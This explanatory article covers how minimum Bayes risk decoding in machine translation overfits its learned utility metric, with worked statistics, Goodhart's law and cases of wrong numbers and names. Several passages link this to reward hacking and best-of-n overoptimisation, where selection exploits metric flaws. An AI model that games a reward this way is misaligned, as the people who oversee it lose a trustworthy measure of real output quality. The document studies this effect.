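# Overfitting of minimum Bayes risk decoding to its utility metric, and whether larger metrics reduce it

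## How minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a learned metric

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses one output from many candidates that a language model produces for the same input. An automatic quality metric compares the candidates with one another, and the candidate with the best average score becomes the output. Researchers in speech recognition and statistical machine translation used the method two decades ago, and researchers in neural machine translation took it up again around 2020. Because the choice depends on the metric's scores, the output can contain errors that the metric misses, and the metric's score is no longer a reliable measure of the output's quality. Researchers call this problem metric overfitting, metric bias or reward hacking. Larger metrics, with billions of parameters instead of hundreds of millions, might reduce it.

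### Why the most probable output is often a poor one

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the target language. A decision rule then selects one translation from that distribution, and the usual rule is to look for the most probable sequence. Exact search normally takes too much computation, so systems approximate it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at every step, while beam search keeps several of the best partial translations at each step.

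Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search algorithm and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of them, the model's most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, against 30.3 for beam search and 29.3 for greedy decoding. Beam search scored higher because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. Label smoothing, a training technique that moves some probability away from the correct token, may be part of the cause. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) puts the loss at about five percentage points per token, which a long translation incurs many times and an empty one only once.

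Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on the decision rule. They drew 1,000 random samples per sentence from their models and added up the probability of the distinct translations. On average, these covered only 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability for German and English news, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. For nearly half of the sentences translated from English into German, all 1,000 samples were different. When a model spreads its probability this thinly, the most probable translation is close to an arbitrary choice. Yet the samples taken together resembled human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order. On the news sentences, the best of 15 to 25 samples beat beam search when it was chosen using a human reference, so the remaining problem was to choose well without a reference.

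### The procedure

MBR decoding replaces the missing reference with the model's other samples. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, borrow an older description of the result as a "consensus" translation, the one closest on average to all the likely ones. An empty string or a copy of the source sentence resembles few of the other samples, so it scores low even where the model gives it a high probability. The steps are these:

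1. Sample a set of candidates, *H*, from the model.
2. Take a set of pseudo-references, *R*. These are also samples from the model, and most systems simply reuse the candidates.
3. Score every candidate *h* against every pseudo-reference *r* with the utility metric *u*(*h*, *r*). The scores form a matrix with one row per candidate and one column per pseudo-reference.
4. Average each row.
5. Output the candidate whose row has the highest average.

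As a formula:

$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \underset{h \in H}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u(h, r)$$

The name "minimum Bayes risk" (MBR) comes from statistical decision theory, where risk means expected loss. Minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility. Ideally, the expectation would be taken over the distribution of translations that human translators might write. That distribution is unknown, so MBR decoding uses the model's distribution instead and approximates it with a finite sample. Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the most probable output is also MBR decoding, with a metric that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

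A case with three candidates shows the arithmetic. Each row holds one candidate's scores against the other two.

| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.82 | – | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.65 | – | 0.70 |

A wins. B has the highest single score in the table, 0.82, but its low score against C pulls its average down. The scores need not be symmetric, since A scores 0.80 against B while B scores 0.82 against A. Many implementations also score each candidate against itself, which doesn't change the ranking as long as every candidate gets the same self-score.

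Suppose a different metric scores C at 0.85 against A and 0.75 against B, and agrees with the first metric on everything else. C's average rises to 0.80, so C wins. A ten-point difference on two comparisons changes the output, even though the model and the samples are the same. The higher scores may reflect a real merit in C, in which case the user gets a better translation, but if the second metric failed to detect a mistake, the user gets a translation that contains it.

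The length of real outputs also depends on the metric. In Müller and Sennrich's German-to-French experiments, the human references averaged 20.19 tokens. MBR translations averaged 19.55 tokens with a version of BLEU and 20.89 with a version of the character-overlap metric chrF that rewards coverage of the reference.

The method takes a lot of computation because it makes many comparisons. If *N* candidates also serve as the pseudo-references, the metric has to run about *N*² times for each input, but the two sets can differ in size. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared 405 samples with one another, which took 164,025 metric calls per sentence. They also scored 1,005 candidates against 100 pseudo-references, which took 100,500 calls and gave higher scores on all three of their language pairs. Having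 more candidates seems to matter more than estimating each candidate's average score precisely.

### Quality estimation reranking

Some metrics need no reference at all. A quality estimation (QE) metric scores a translation from the source sentence alone, and QE reranking outputs whichever candidate gets the highest such score:

$$h^{\text{QE}} = \underset{h \in H}{\arg\max}\ q(x, h)$$

Here *x* is the source and *q* the QE metric. Computation grows with *N* instead of *N*², since each candidate needs one score. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compares the two methods and describes a hybrid in which QE scores shorten the candidate list and MBR decoding then chooses from it. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) cites earlier work in which QE reranking gave benefits comparable to those of MBR decoding.

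In MBR decoding, a strange candidate must score well against many other samples to be selected. QE reranking lacks this safeguard because it scores each candidate without comparing it with the others, so a single mistaken score can be enough to select one.

### Lexical and learned metrics

Lexical metrics measure the surface overlap between two texts. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words and penalises outputs that are too short, while chrF counts matching runs of characters. Both take little compute, but they give a correct paraphrase a lower score for using different words.

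Learned metrics are neural networks that predict the rating a person would give a translation. Their training data come mostly from two kinds of human evaluation. In direct assessment, a rater scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and label its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a penalty. A common weighting is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. Lower MQM scores are therefore better, and they usually range from 0 to 25.

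Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, describe a typical way to train a learned metric. They start from an encoder, a network already trained to represent text in many languages. The encoder reads the translation together with the source, the reference or both, and a small added layer turns its output into a score. Training reduces the squared difference between that score and the score a human gave. The team trained first on about a million direct assessments in 36 language pairs, then on 176,000 MQM samples in 14. xCOMET also learns to mark errors in the translation. Because critical errors are rare in such data, the team added artificial ones, for instance by replacing a translation with an unrelated sentence.

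Versions of the same metric can be trained on different ratings. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) uses two versions of COMET, one trained on direct assessments and one on MQM scores.

Learned metrics agree with human judgement much better than lexical ones do, but still far from perfectly, so they could often rank the wrong candidate first. Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022), in *COMET-22*, measured how closely metrics' rankings of individual translations agree with human MQM scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across three language pairs, the lexical metric BLEU averaged 0.141, while the learned metrics BLEURT and COMET-22 averaged 0.370 and 0.437.

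Sizes differ by a factor of about twenty:

| Metric | Type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | QE | 0.55 billion |
| CometKiwi-23-XL | QE | 3.5 billion |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | QE | 10.7 billion |
| XCOMET-XL | with or without reference | 3.5 billion |
| XCOMET-XXL | with or without reference | 10.7 billion |

The CometKiwi parameter counts are for the encoders and come from *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023). The model card for the public release of the largest model, Unbabel's *wmt23 cometkiwi da xxl*, lists 10.5 billion instead of 10.7 billion, but the difference is too small to matter here.

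More confusingly, some names refer to more than one system. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition entry that combined six models for direct assessments and eleven for MQM. COMET-22 also combined models in competition, but the model card for the downloadable version, Unbabel's *wmt22-comet-da*, lists a single encoder, XLM-R, and no parameter count. The Large version of XLM-R and CometKiwi-22's encoder both have 24 layers and the same number of attention heads, so the downloadable COMET-22 probably also has about 0.55 billion parameters. BLEURT-20 uses a different encoder, RemBERT, which has 32 layers. Many later experiments also use MetricX-23 and its QE counterpart, MetricX-QE.

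### The human evaluation that favoured BLEURT

The original case for learned metrics in MBR decoding comes from *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* by Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021). They say they were the first to use neural metrics as the utility. They saw three ways the method could fail. The model's samples might be a bad substitute for human translations. The metric might be unreliable when the reference is itself a poor machine translation. And even outputs that score well against real human references might not please human judges, because winning candidates can be unlike the texts the metric was designed for. Automatic scores cannot rule out the third problem, so the team hired nine professional translators to do MQM ratings.

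The experiments used translation models of 375 million parameters for English to German and German to English, trained without label smoothing. Each model drew 1,000 samples for every sentence of a 2021 news test set. Scoring each sample against all 1,000 took a million metric calls per sentence. The baseline was beam search that kept four partial translations at each step. The BLEURT column below is for English to German.

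| Output | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM, English to German | MQM, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 75.6 | 0.388 | 0.447 |
| Beam search | 71.6 | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 70.5 | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 71.4 | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 77.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 79.0 | 1.661 | 0.272 |

For translation into German, minimum Bayes risk decoding with either version of BLEURT lowered the error score by roughly a fifth compared with beam search, and both improvements were statistically significant. With BLEURT v0.2, major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7. For translation into English, the improvements were small, and the team did not mark them as significant. The human translation into English had the worst score because it contained critical errors.

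MBR decoding with BLEU selected translations close to the beam search output, whereas MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 selected translations to which the model assigned much lower probability. For translation into German, the BLEU score of the BLEURT selections dropped from 34.3 to 25.4, but the professional raters preferred them, which was a good reason not to rely on BLEU to evaluate them.

QE reranking did badly in the same study. On a scale from 0 to 6, where higher is better, translators rated beam search at 4.47 and MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 at 4.67, but they rated reranking with two QE versions of COMET at only 4.05 and 3.44. Freitag and colleagues suspected that the candidate lists were the cause, because some samples had little or nothing to do with the source sentence.

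Learned metrics became the usual choice for MBR decoding, although Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, later found that MBR decoding with a single metric did not improve human ratings over greedy decoding. Metric scores and human ratings had already disagreed in the 2021 experiments. BLEURT v0.2 scored the German translations it selected above the human translation, 79.0 to 75.6, but raters found more than four times as much wrong with them as with the human translation. When the team repeated the experiment with a weaker translation model of 93 million parameters, MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered the translators' rating from 4.31 to 3.55.

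## What it means to overfit a metric

Metric overfitting occurs when the utility metric's score rises more than quality does. Quality loss is the stronger case, in which the chosen outputs are worse than those of ordinary decoding, usually greedy decoding. The 2021 experiments with BLEURT showed overfitting with the larger translation model and quality loss with the weaker one.

Metric scores and quality have different units, so an exact definition of overfitting needs a common scale. One choice is to measure both in standard deviations across the candidates for an input. If MBR decoding changes the score by Δ*S* and quality by Δ*Q*, both relative to ordinary decoding, then overfitting means Δ*S* > Δ*Q* and quality loss means Δ*Q* < 0.

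Overfitting makes the score a misleading measure of quality, but the chosen output can still be a good one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar distinction about choosing between treatments in randomised experiments. The estimate for the winning treatment may be much too high, but a decision maker who only wants the best treatment loses nothing if the winner really is the best.

In machine learning, "overfitting" usually refers to a model and its training data. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes it as fitting the training data so closely that the model cannot reproduce its performance on other data. MBR decoding does not change the weights of the model or the metric. Testing on new data, the usual check for overfitting, doesn't reveal the problem, because the same metric is used to select the new outputs and its scores for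 them are inflated too. Detecting the problem requires evaluating the outputs with something other than that metric.

### Four sources of the gap

Even a metric that is right on average will score some candidates too high and others too low, and taking the maximum favours those it scores too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. A learned metric normally gives the same texts the same score every time, so its error is random only in the sense that it follows no recognisable pattern.

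Other errors are systematic. A metric has a systematic bias if it scores a whole class of candidates too high, such as long translations or translations with a wrong number. This bias can lead to bad choices even without randomness. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with noiseless data and a model of the wrong functional form. The model's top-ranked option has a predicted value comparable to the best achievable value, but its real value is zero.

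Using too few pseudo-references adds sampling noise. With four, a candidate can be selected because it happens to resemble two of them. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, translated English into German with 256 candidates per sentence and chrF as the utility metric. Going from 4 pseudo-references to 256 raised the chrF score from 50.4 to 52.5 and the COMET score from 73.6 to 75.7. With 4, the chosen translations scored slightly lower on chrF than the baseline, even though they were selected using chrF.

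Hu and Tang (2026) measured the same kind of noise in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The final score overstated accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Hu and Tang separate noise that all candidates share from noise that differs between them, and only the second kind affects which candidate ranks first. In MBR decoding, for example, an unusual pseudo-reference that lowers every candidate's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

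The generating model can also make the same mistake in many of its samples. Suppose 70 of 100 samples translate "bank" as the side of a river when the source means a financial institution. A correct candidate then differs from most of the pseudo-references and scores low, even if the metric compares texts perfectly. Kovacs and colleagues found that MBR decoding made translations less accurate in their study, and they suggest one reason is that a fluent invention gets a high score when it appears in many pseudo-references, particularly if the metric doesn't use the source.

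MBR decoding tends to reject mistakes that appear in only a few samples. When Müller and Sennrich trained models on data in which about 10% of the examples were untranslated copies of the source, beam search produced copies about half the time and MBR decoding less than 10% of the time. This protection weakens when a model repeats the same mistake across samples, and better models may not do this less often. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that how often language models give the same wrong answer across samples stays level or increases as models get larger.

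*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on how much expected utility MBR decoding loses compared with an ideal choice. One term in the limit is sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of pseudo-references, so halving it takes four times as many. Another is the distance between the model's distribution and the human one, which more samples do not reduce. When the metric is wrong, there is a further term that more samples or training data do not remove. The proofs apply to metrics that compare two texts by multiplying their numerical representations. COMET and MetricX work differently, so the result is only a guide for them.

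Scoring the chosen outputs with the same metric, but against a human reference, exposes some of these problems and leaves others hidden:

| Source of the gap | Do more pseudo-references reduce it? | Does a human reference expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random metric error | Partly | Partly |
| Systematic metric bias | No | Usually not |
| Few pseudo-references | Yes | Yes |
| Mistakes the model repeats | No | Yes, if the metric can detect them |

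Averaging a candidate's scores over many references removes only part of the metric's random error. The error specific to each pair of texts averages out, but the error specific to the candidate recurs with every reference.

### Random error alone

A simple model shows how much damage random error can do. Suppose that scores and quality both follow a normal distribution across the candidates, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is *r*. A candidate with score *s* then has an expected quality of *rs*. If *m*<sub>N</sub> is the expected highest score among *N* candidates, the winner's expected quality is

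$$E[Q_{\text{winner}}] = r\,m_N$$

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for the highest score:

$$m_N \approx (0.2069\,\ln \ln N + 0.942)^4$$

For 100 candidates the exact value is about 2.51.

| Candidates | Gain in score | Gain in quality, *r* = 0.3 | Gain in quality, *r* = 0.5 |
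|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 |

With 100 candidates, the score overstates the improvement by 1.76 standard deviations at *r* = 0.3 and by 1.25 at *r* = 0.5. A higher *r* therefore reduces overfitting and improves the outputs. Choosing from 10 candidates with the *r* = 0.5 metric gives about the same quality as choosing from 100 with the *r* = 0.3 metric. This is the simplest reason to expect larger metrics to help, if size raises *r*.

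A win rate would be even more misleading. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes, for the same kind of selection, that the best of *n* responses beats a fresh random one with probability *n*/(*n* + 1) when the same metric is used for both selection and evaluation. With 100 candidates, that probability is 99%, but in the normal model the selected response is truly better than a random candidate only about 71% of the time at *r* = 0.3 and 83% at *r* = 0.5.

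The apparent size of the overstatement also depends on the scale of the scores. If a score is quality plus independent noise in the same units, only a fraction *r*² of the measured gain is real (25% at *r* = 0.5 and 9% at *r* = 0.3). Hu and Tang use a formula of this kind. A metric that minimises squared error should instead pull its uncertain predictions towards the mean. In the ideal case, the winner's predicted quality would be right on average. But shrinking all the scores in the same proportion does not change their order, so the same candidate still wins.

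The expected gain in quality in this model is never negative as long as *r* is above zero, and it grows with the number of candidates. However, the gain is relative to the average candidate, and greedy decoding usually does better than that, since single random samples gave the worst translations in Müller and Sennrich's comparison. If the greedy output were one standard deviation better than the average sample, then choosing the best of 100 with *r* = 0.3 would, on average, produce a worse output than greedy decoding. A weak metric can therefore reduce quality relative to greedy decoding even if it is unbiased, but weakness alone would not make the chosen output worse on average than a random candidate.

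### An error that the metric overrates

Now suppose that 5% of the candidates contain a serious error, and that the metric mistakenly scores these candidates one standard deviation higher. Everything else stays the same, including the correlation *r* among candidates of the same kind. The probability that a flawed candidate wins is

$$P(\text{flawed wins}) = 0.05\,N \int \varphi(x-1)\,\big[0.95\,\Phi(x) + 0.05\,\Phi(x-1)\big]^{N-1}\,dx$$

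where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ the probability of a value below *x*. The expression in square brackets is the chance that any one other candidate scores less than *x*.

The effect on quality depends on how bad the error is. The last two columns show the gain over a randomly picked candidate if the error lowers quality by three standard deviations.

| Candidates | Chance that a flawed one wins | Gain in quality, *r* = 0.3 | Gain in quality, *r* = 0.5 |
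|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 16% | +0.12 | +0.42 |
| 100 | 32% | −0.11 | +0.36 |
| 1,000 | 50% | −0.47 | +0.12 |
| 10,000 | 66% | −0.80 | −0.10 |

As the number of candidates grows, flawed ones win more often because a fixed bonus matters most among the highest scores. Candidates with and without the error are mixed together near the average, but those with the error are heavily overrepresented among the few with extremely high scores. The gain in score keeps growing, from 1.64 standard deviations for 10 candidates to 4.14 for 10,000, so the metric's own output would not reveal the problem.

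Correlation would not reveal it either. With *r* = 0.5 among candidates of the same kind, the overall correlation between score and quality in this example is 0.29. A metric with the same overall correlation but only random error would improve quality by 0.88 with 100 candidates and by 1.35 with 10,000. The biased metric changes it by 0.36 and −0.10. Two metrics that agree equally well with human ratings over all the candidates can therefore give very different results when used to choose the output. The results depend on the metric's errors among the candidates it scores highest, and a correlation over ordinary translations reveals little about those errors.

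The figures depend on the assumptions. If the serious error lowered quality by only one standard deviation, the best of 100 would still beat a random candidate at *r* = 0.3. The bonus could just as well be smaller than one standard deviation, or the error could be rarer.

### Bias and diversity across pseudo-references

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, analyse what averaging over pseudo-references can correct. They treat each pseudo-reference as a separate judge of every candidate. Let *u*<sub>ij</sub> be the score of candidate *i* against pseudo-reference *j*, *ū*<sub>i</sub> the candidate's average score, and *û*<sub>i</sub> the quality that humans would assign to it. The squared error of the average score then splits exactly into two parts, each averaged over all candidates and pseudo-references:

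$$\underbrace{E_i\big[(\hat u_i-\bar u_i)^2\big]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{E_{i,j}\big[(\hat u_i-u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{E_{i,j}\big[(\bar u_i-u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{diversity}}$$

The formula comes from research on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. "Bias" here means the average squared error of the individual scores, so it includes random error as well as systematic bias. Diversity is how much the individual scores differ from their average.

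Suppose a candidate's true quality is 0.6. If its scores against two pseudo-references are 0.5 and 0.9, the bias is 0.05, the diversity is 0.04 and the squared error of the average is 0.01. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.9 instead, the bias is still 0.05, but the diversity is only 0.01 and the error is 0.04. The individual scores are off by 0.1 and 0.3 in both cases, but in the first case the errors have opposite signs and partly cancel out, while in the second both scores are too high.

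So averaging helps to the extent that the pseudo-references lead to different mistakes. It does not correct for an error that the metric overrates by the same amount against every pseudo-reference, or for a mistake that the model makes in nearly all its samples. The same reasoning led Kamigaito and colleagues to also average over retrained copies of a metric. They prove that diversity cannot be increased freely, because it shares a term with bias. When bias approaches zero, diversity must too, because scores that all match the human rating also match one another.

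Their experiments covered translation, summarisation and image captioning. Sampling directly from the model's distribution, without restricting it to likely tokens, had the highest bias on most of the datasets. But it sometimes gave better results than more restricted sampling, and the team attributes this to the greater diversity of the unrestricted samples.

These experiments provide little evidence about metric overfitting, though, because the team used the same metric to choose the outputs and to evaluate them. Human ratings of every candidate would have cost too much, so they replaced the human quality in the formula with the metric's score against a human reference. Such a test can't detect errors that the metric also makes with human references.

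A second limitation is that the formula averages over all candidates, while decoding outputs only one. If a metric scores 99 candidates perfectly and overrates a single bad one enough for it to win, the average error is small but the output is bad. Consistent with this, in the experiments the bias of the chosen candidate was more informative about performance than the bias over all candidates.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

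This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms by which this happens, drawn from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, and three of them apply directly to MBR decoding.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of an imperfect correlation, as in the model with random error alone. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian reasoning can correct the estimate. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds. An example would be winning candidates unlike anything in the metric's training data.

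Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a metric may learn to score long answers highly, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. The remaining mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires a system that deliberately manipulates the metric, and sampling from a fixed model involves no such manipulation.

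El-Mhamdi and Hoang study Goodhart's law by writing the measure as the true goal plus an error. They call the law weak when optimising the measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. When the errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, they find only a very weak effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the normal case "benign" because the goal keeps improving even as the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates falls towards zero.

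Harm becomes possible when very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, or when the error depends on the goal. For such thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can be before the measure stops being useful. A correlation of 0.9 justifies picking from about the top half, while picking the top 1%, which is about as selective as choosing the best of 100 candidates, requires a correlation of 0.99995. No translation metric is close to that, so it would be useful to know how thick the tails of real metrics' errors are, but neither paper measures this.

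The strong law differs slightly from quality loss, because quality loss depends on the baseline. In the example with an overrated error and *r* = 0.5, quality falls as the pool grows from 10 candidates to 1,000, so the extra selection does harm, but the output is still better than a random candidate.

Metric overfitting corresponds to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward function instead of doing what its designers wanted. Kovacs and colleagues regard metric bias in MBR decoding as an instance of reward hacking. *Privacy Without Regret* measures a "hacking gap", the average error of the reward model on the response it selects. This is close to the definition of metric overfitting used here.

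QE reranking is the same procedure as best-of-*n* sampling, in which a reward model picks one of *n* responses. *Decision System Engineering* summarises earlier findings that, under best-of-*n*, the reward keeps rising with *n* while true quality peaks and then falls, as in the example with *r* = 0.5. Training a model on the reward can overfit it further than decoding does, because training can make outputs likely that the original model would almost never produce, while decoding can only choose from what the model sampled.

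### Two hard cases

With COMET as the utility metric and 256 pseudo-references, Soetedjo and colleagues raised the COMET score by 8.0 points over their baseline, while BLEU fell by 0.5. They count this as overfitting, which they define as a gain on the utility metric at the expense of off-target metrics, meaning those not used to choose the translations. If overfitting is supposed to mean lower translation quality, the drop in BLEU is weak evidence of it, since BLEU also fell on the translations that raters preferred in 2021.

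The other off-target metrics rose in the same experiment, BLEURT by 3.3 points and chrF by 0.5, so quality probably improved. But there are still signs of overfitting. When BLEURT was the utility metric, its own score rose by 7.4 points and COMET's by only 2.0. Both COMET and BLEURT rose far more when used as the utility metric than when the other was used, although part of that difference could reflect real improvements that only one of them measures.

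Overfitting to a metric is harder to notice when translation quality doesn't fall. When Kovacs and colleagues used COMET-22 as the utility metric, the outputs scored higher than greedy decoding on all nine general-purpose learned metrics they reported, on average across 14 language pairs. But human raters who judged the outputs for two of those pairs, English to German and Chinese to English, found no general improvement.

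The likely explanation is shared bias, an error that two metrics have in common. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues point out in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that evaluating with a different metric works only if the two metrics have nothing in common beyond their agreement with human judgement. Most learned metrics have similar architectures and training data, so agreement among nine of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent metrics. However, the human evaluation covered only 400 passages per language pair, with one rater per passage, so it could have missed a small improvement.

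## Translation errors that metrics miss and selection finds

Learned metrics barely penalise some serious errors, such as wrong numbers and wrong names. MBR decoding can therefore select a translation with such an error because its wording is slightly better. Errors that a metric barely penalises become more common in the selected translations, where researchers can count them, so MBR decoding is a useful test of the metric.

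### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) proposed this test in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained German-English translation models in both directions on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. They drew 100 samples for each of roughly 1,000 news sentences per direction and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references. They compared the translations selected using COMET with those selected using BLEU and chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.

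In one translation selected with COMET, a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970. In another, the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene". Most of the samples used as pseudo-references had the right numbers and names, so the translation model did not usually make these errors. COMET also uses the source sentence, so it favored these translations even though both the source and most of the pseudo-references contradicted them.

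To count such errors, Amrhein and Sennrich extracted the numbers from each source sentence and its translation and calculated an F1 score, which is 100 if the two sets match exactly. For people's names, they compared the translation with a human translation instead of the source. They also checked the number mismatches by hand, because some, such as "3 pm" and "15:00", are not errors. The last column shows genuine errors as a share of all numbers, for both translation directions combined.

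| Output | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German | Genuine number errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 | – |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | – |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET (direct assessments) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 7.2% |
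| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 16.6% |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 | – |

The COMET version trained on MQM ratings did worst, even though MQM raters mark every error individually. Part of its problem came from the pseudo-references. When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced them with two human translations and selected the sample closest to those, its number score rose from 82.4 to 91.4 for English and from 77.1 to 86.0 for German. Scores for the version trained on direct assessments hardly changed, so its errors seem to come mostly from the metric.

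They also measured the penalty for one error at a time. They took a human translation as the candidate, kept the 100 pseudo-references fixed, made a single change to the candidate and recorded how far its average COMET score fell. The changes were to a digit, a letter or a whole word. They repeated this with two human translations as the references and the beam search output as the candidate. These are the averages for the direct-assessment version:

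| Changed item | Score change, 100 samples as references | Score change, human references |
|---|---|---|
| Number | −0.037 | −0.068 |
| Name | −0.068 | −0.123 |
| Ordinary noun | −0.232 | −0.360 |

When the samples were the references, an error in an ordinary noun lowered the score about six times as much as an error in a number. Replacing a single digit lowered the score by only 0.024 in English and 0.011 in German, whereas switching to the other human translation moved it by 0.111 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. A harmless difference in wording can therefore easily change the score more than a wrong year does.

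The organisers of a 2021 metrics competition at WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, found that COMET usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. Their test isolated the error, whereas sampled candidates differ in many ways at once. Decoding with a metric that passes such a test can still select a translation with a wrong number, because the metric's penalty for that error is too small compared with its penalties for other differences.

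One possible cause was that COMET's training data contained too few of these errors. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to 640,000 ordinary examples, and lowered the human ratings of the altered ones by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations. With the largest reduction, the average penalty for a wrong number grew from 0.037 to 0.393, more than the 0.337 for a noun. But replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun.

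The retrained metric improved decoding modestly. For translation into German, it still did worse than both lexical metrics on numbers and names. Larger shares of artificial examples made it less effective, perhaps because the training data then contained too few unaltered examples for contrast. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that COMET's encoder learns very similar representations for different numbers and rare names before it is trained on human ratings, and that this later training does not easily undo the similarity.

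After retraining, the metric's penalty for a wrong number was about ten times as large, but its rankings of translation systems agreed with human rankings almost as closely as before. The average correlation changed by at most 0.006.

### Length, common words and copies

Müller and Sennrich had found other biases a year earlier, using only lexical metrics. In their German-to-French experiments, random samples averaged 19.99 tokens, close to the 20.19 of the human references. Decoding with a version of chrF that emphasises precision, and so penalises extra text, produced translations averaging only 18.02 tokens. The metric therefore caused the shortening. Scoring each pair of texts in both directions and combining the results didn't remove the bias.

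MBR decoding also overused common words and underused rare ones, although less so than beam search. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate that contains it overlaps less with the others. Learned metrics can recognise synonyms, so they might have less of this bias, but these experiments did not test them.

The preference for typical candidates also helped MBR decoding reject untranslated copies and produce fewer hallucinations, defined here as translations with almost no character overlap with the reference. Müller and Sennrich trained a model on medical texts and tested it on four other kinds, including law and film subtitles. MBR decoding scored higher than beam search on two. But comparing candidates gives much less protection against a single wrong digit than against hallucinations, because a translation with one wrong digit looks almost the same as a correct one.

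Length bias persists in newer learned metrics. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,759 pairs of long and short translations of the same text. Two professional annotators had both judged the translations in each pair equal in quality, so an unbiased metric would score the shorter one higher half the time. The QE version of MetricX-24 scored the shorter one higher in 56.4% of cases for translation out of English and 51.9% into English. For CometKiwi, the figures were 50.4% and 60.4%. These biases are small on average, but QE reranking applies them to every choice.

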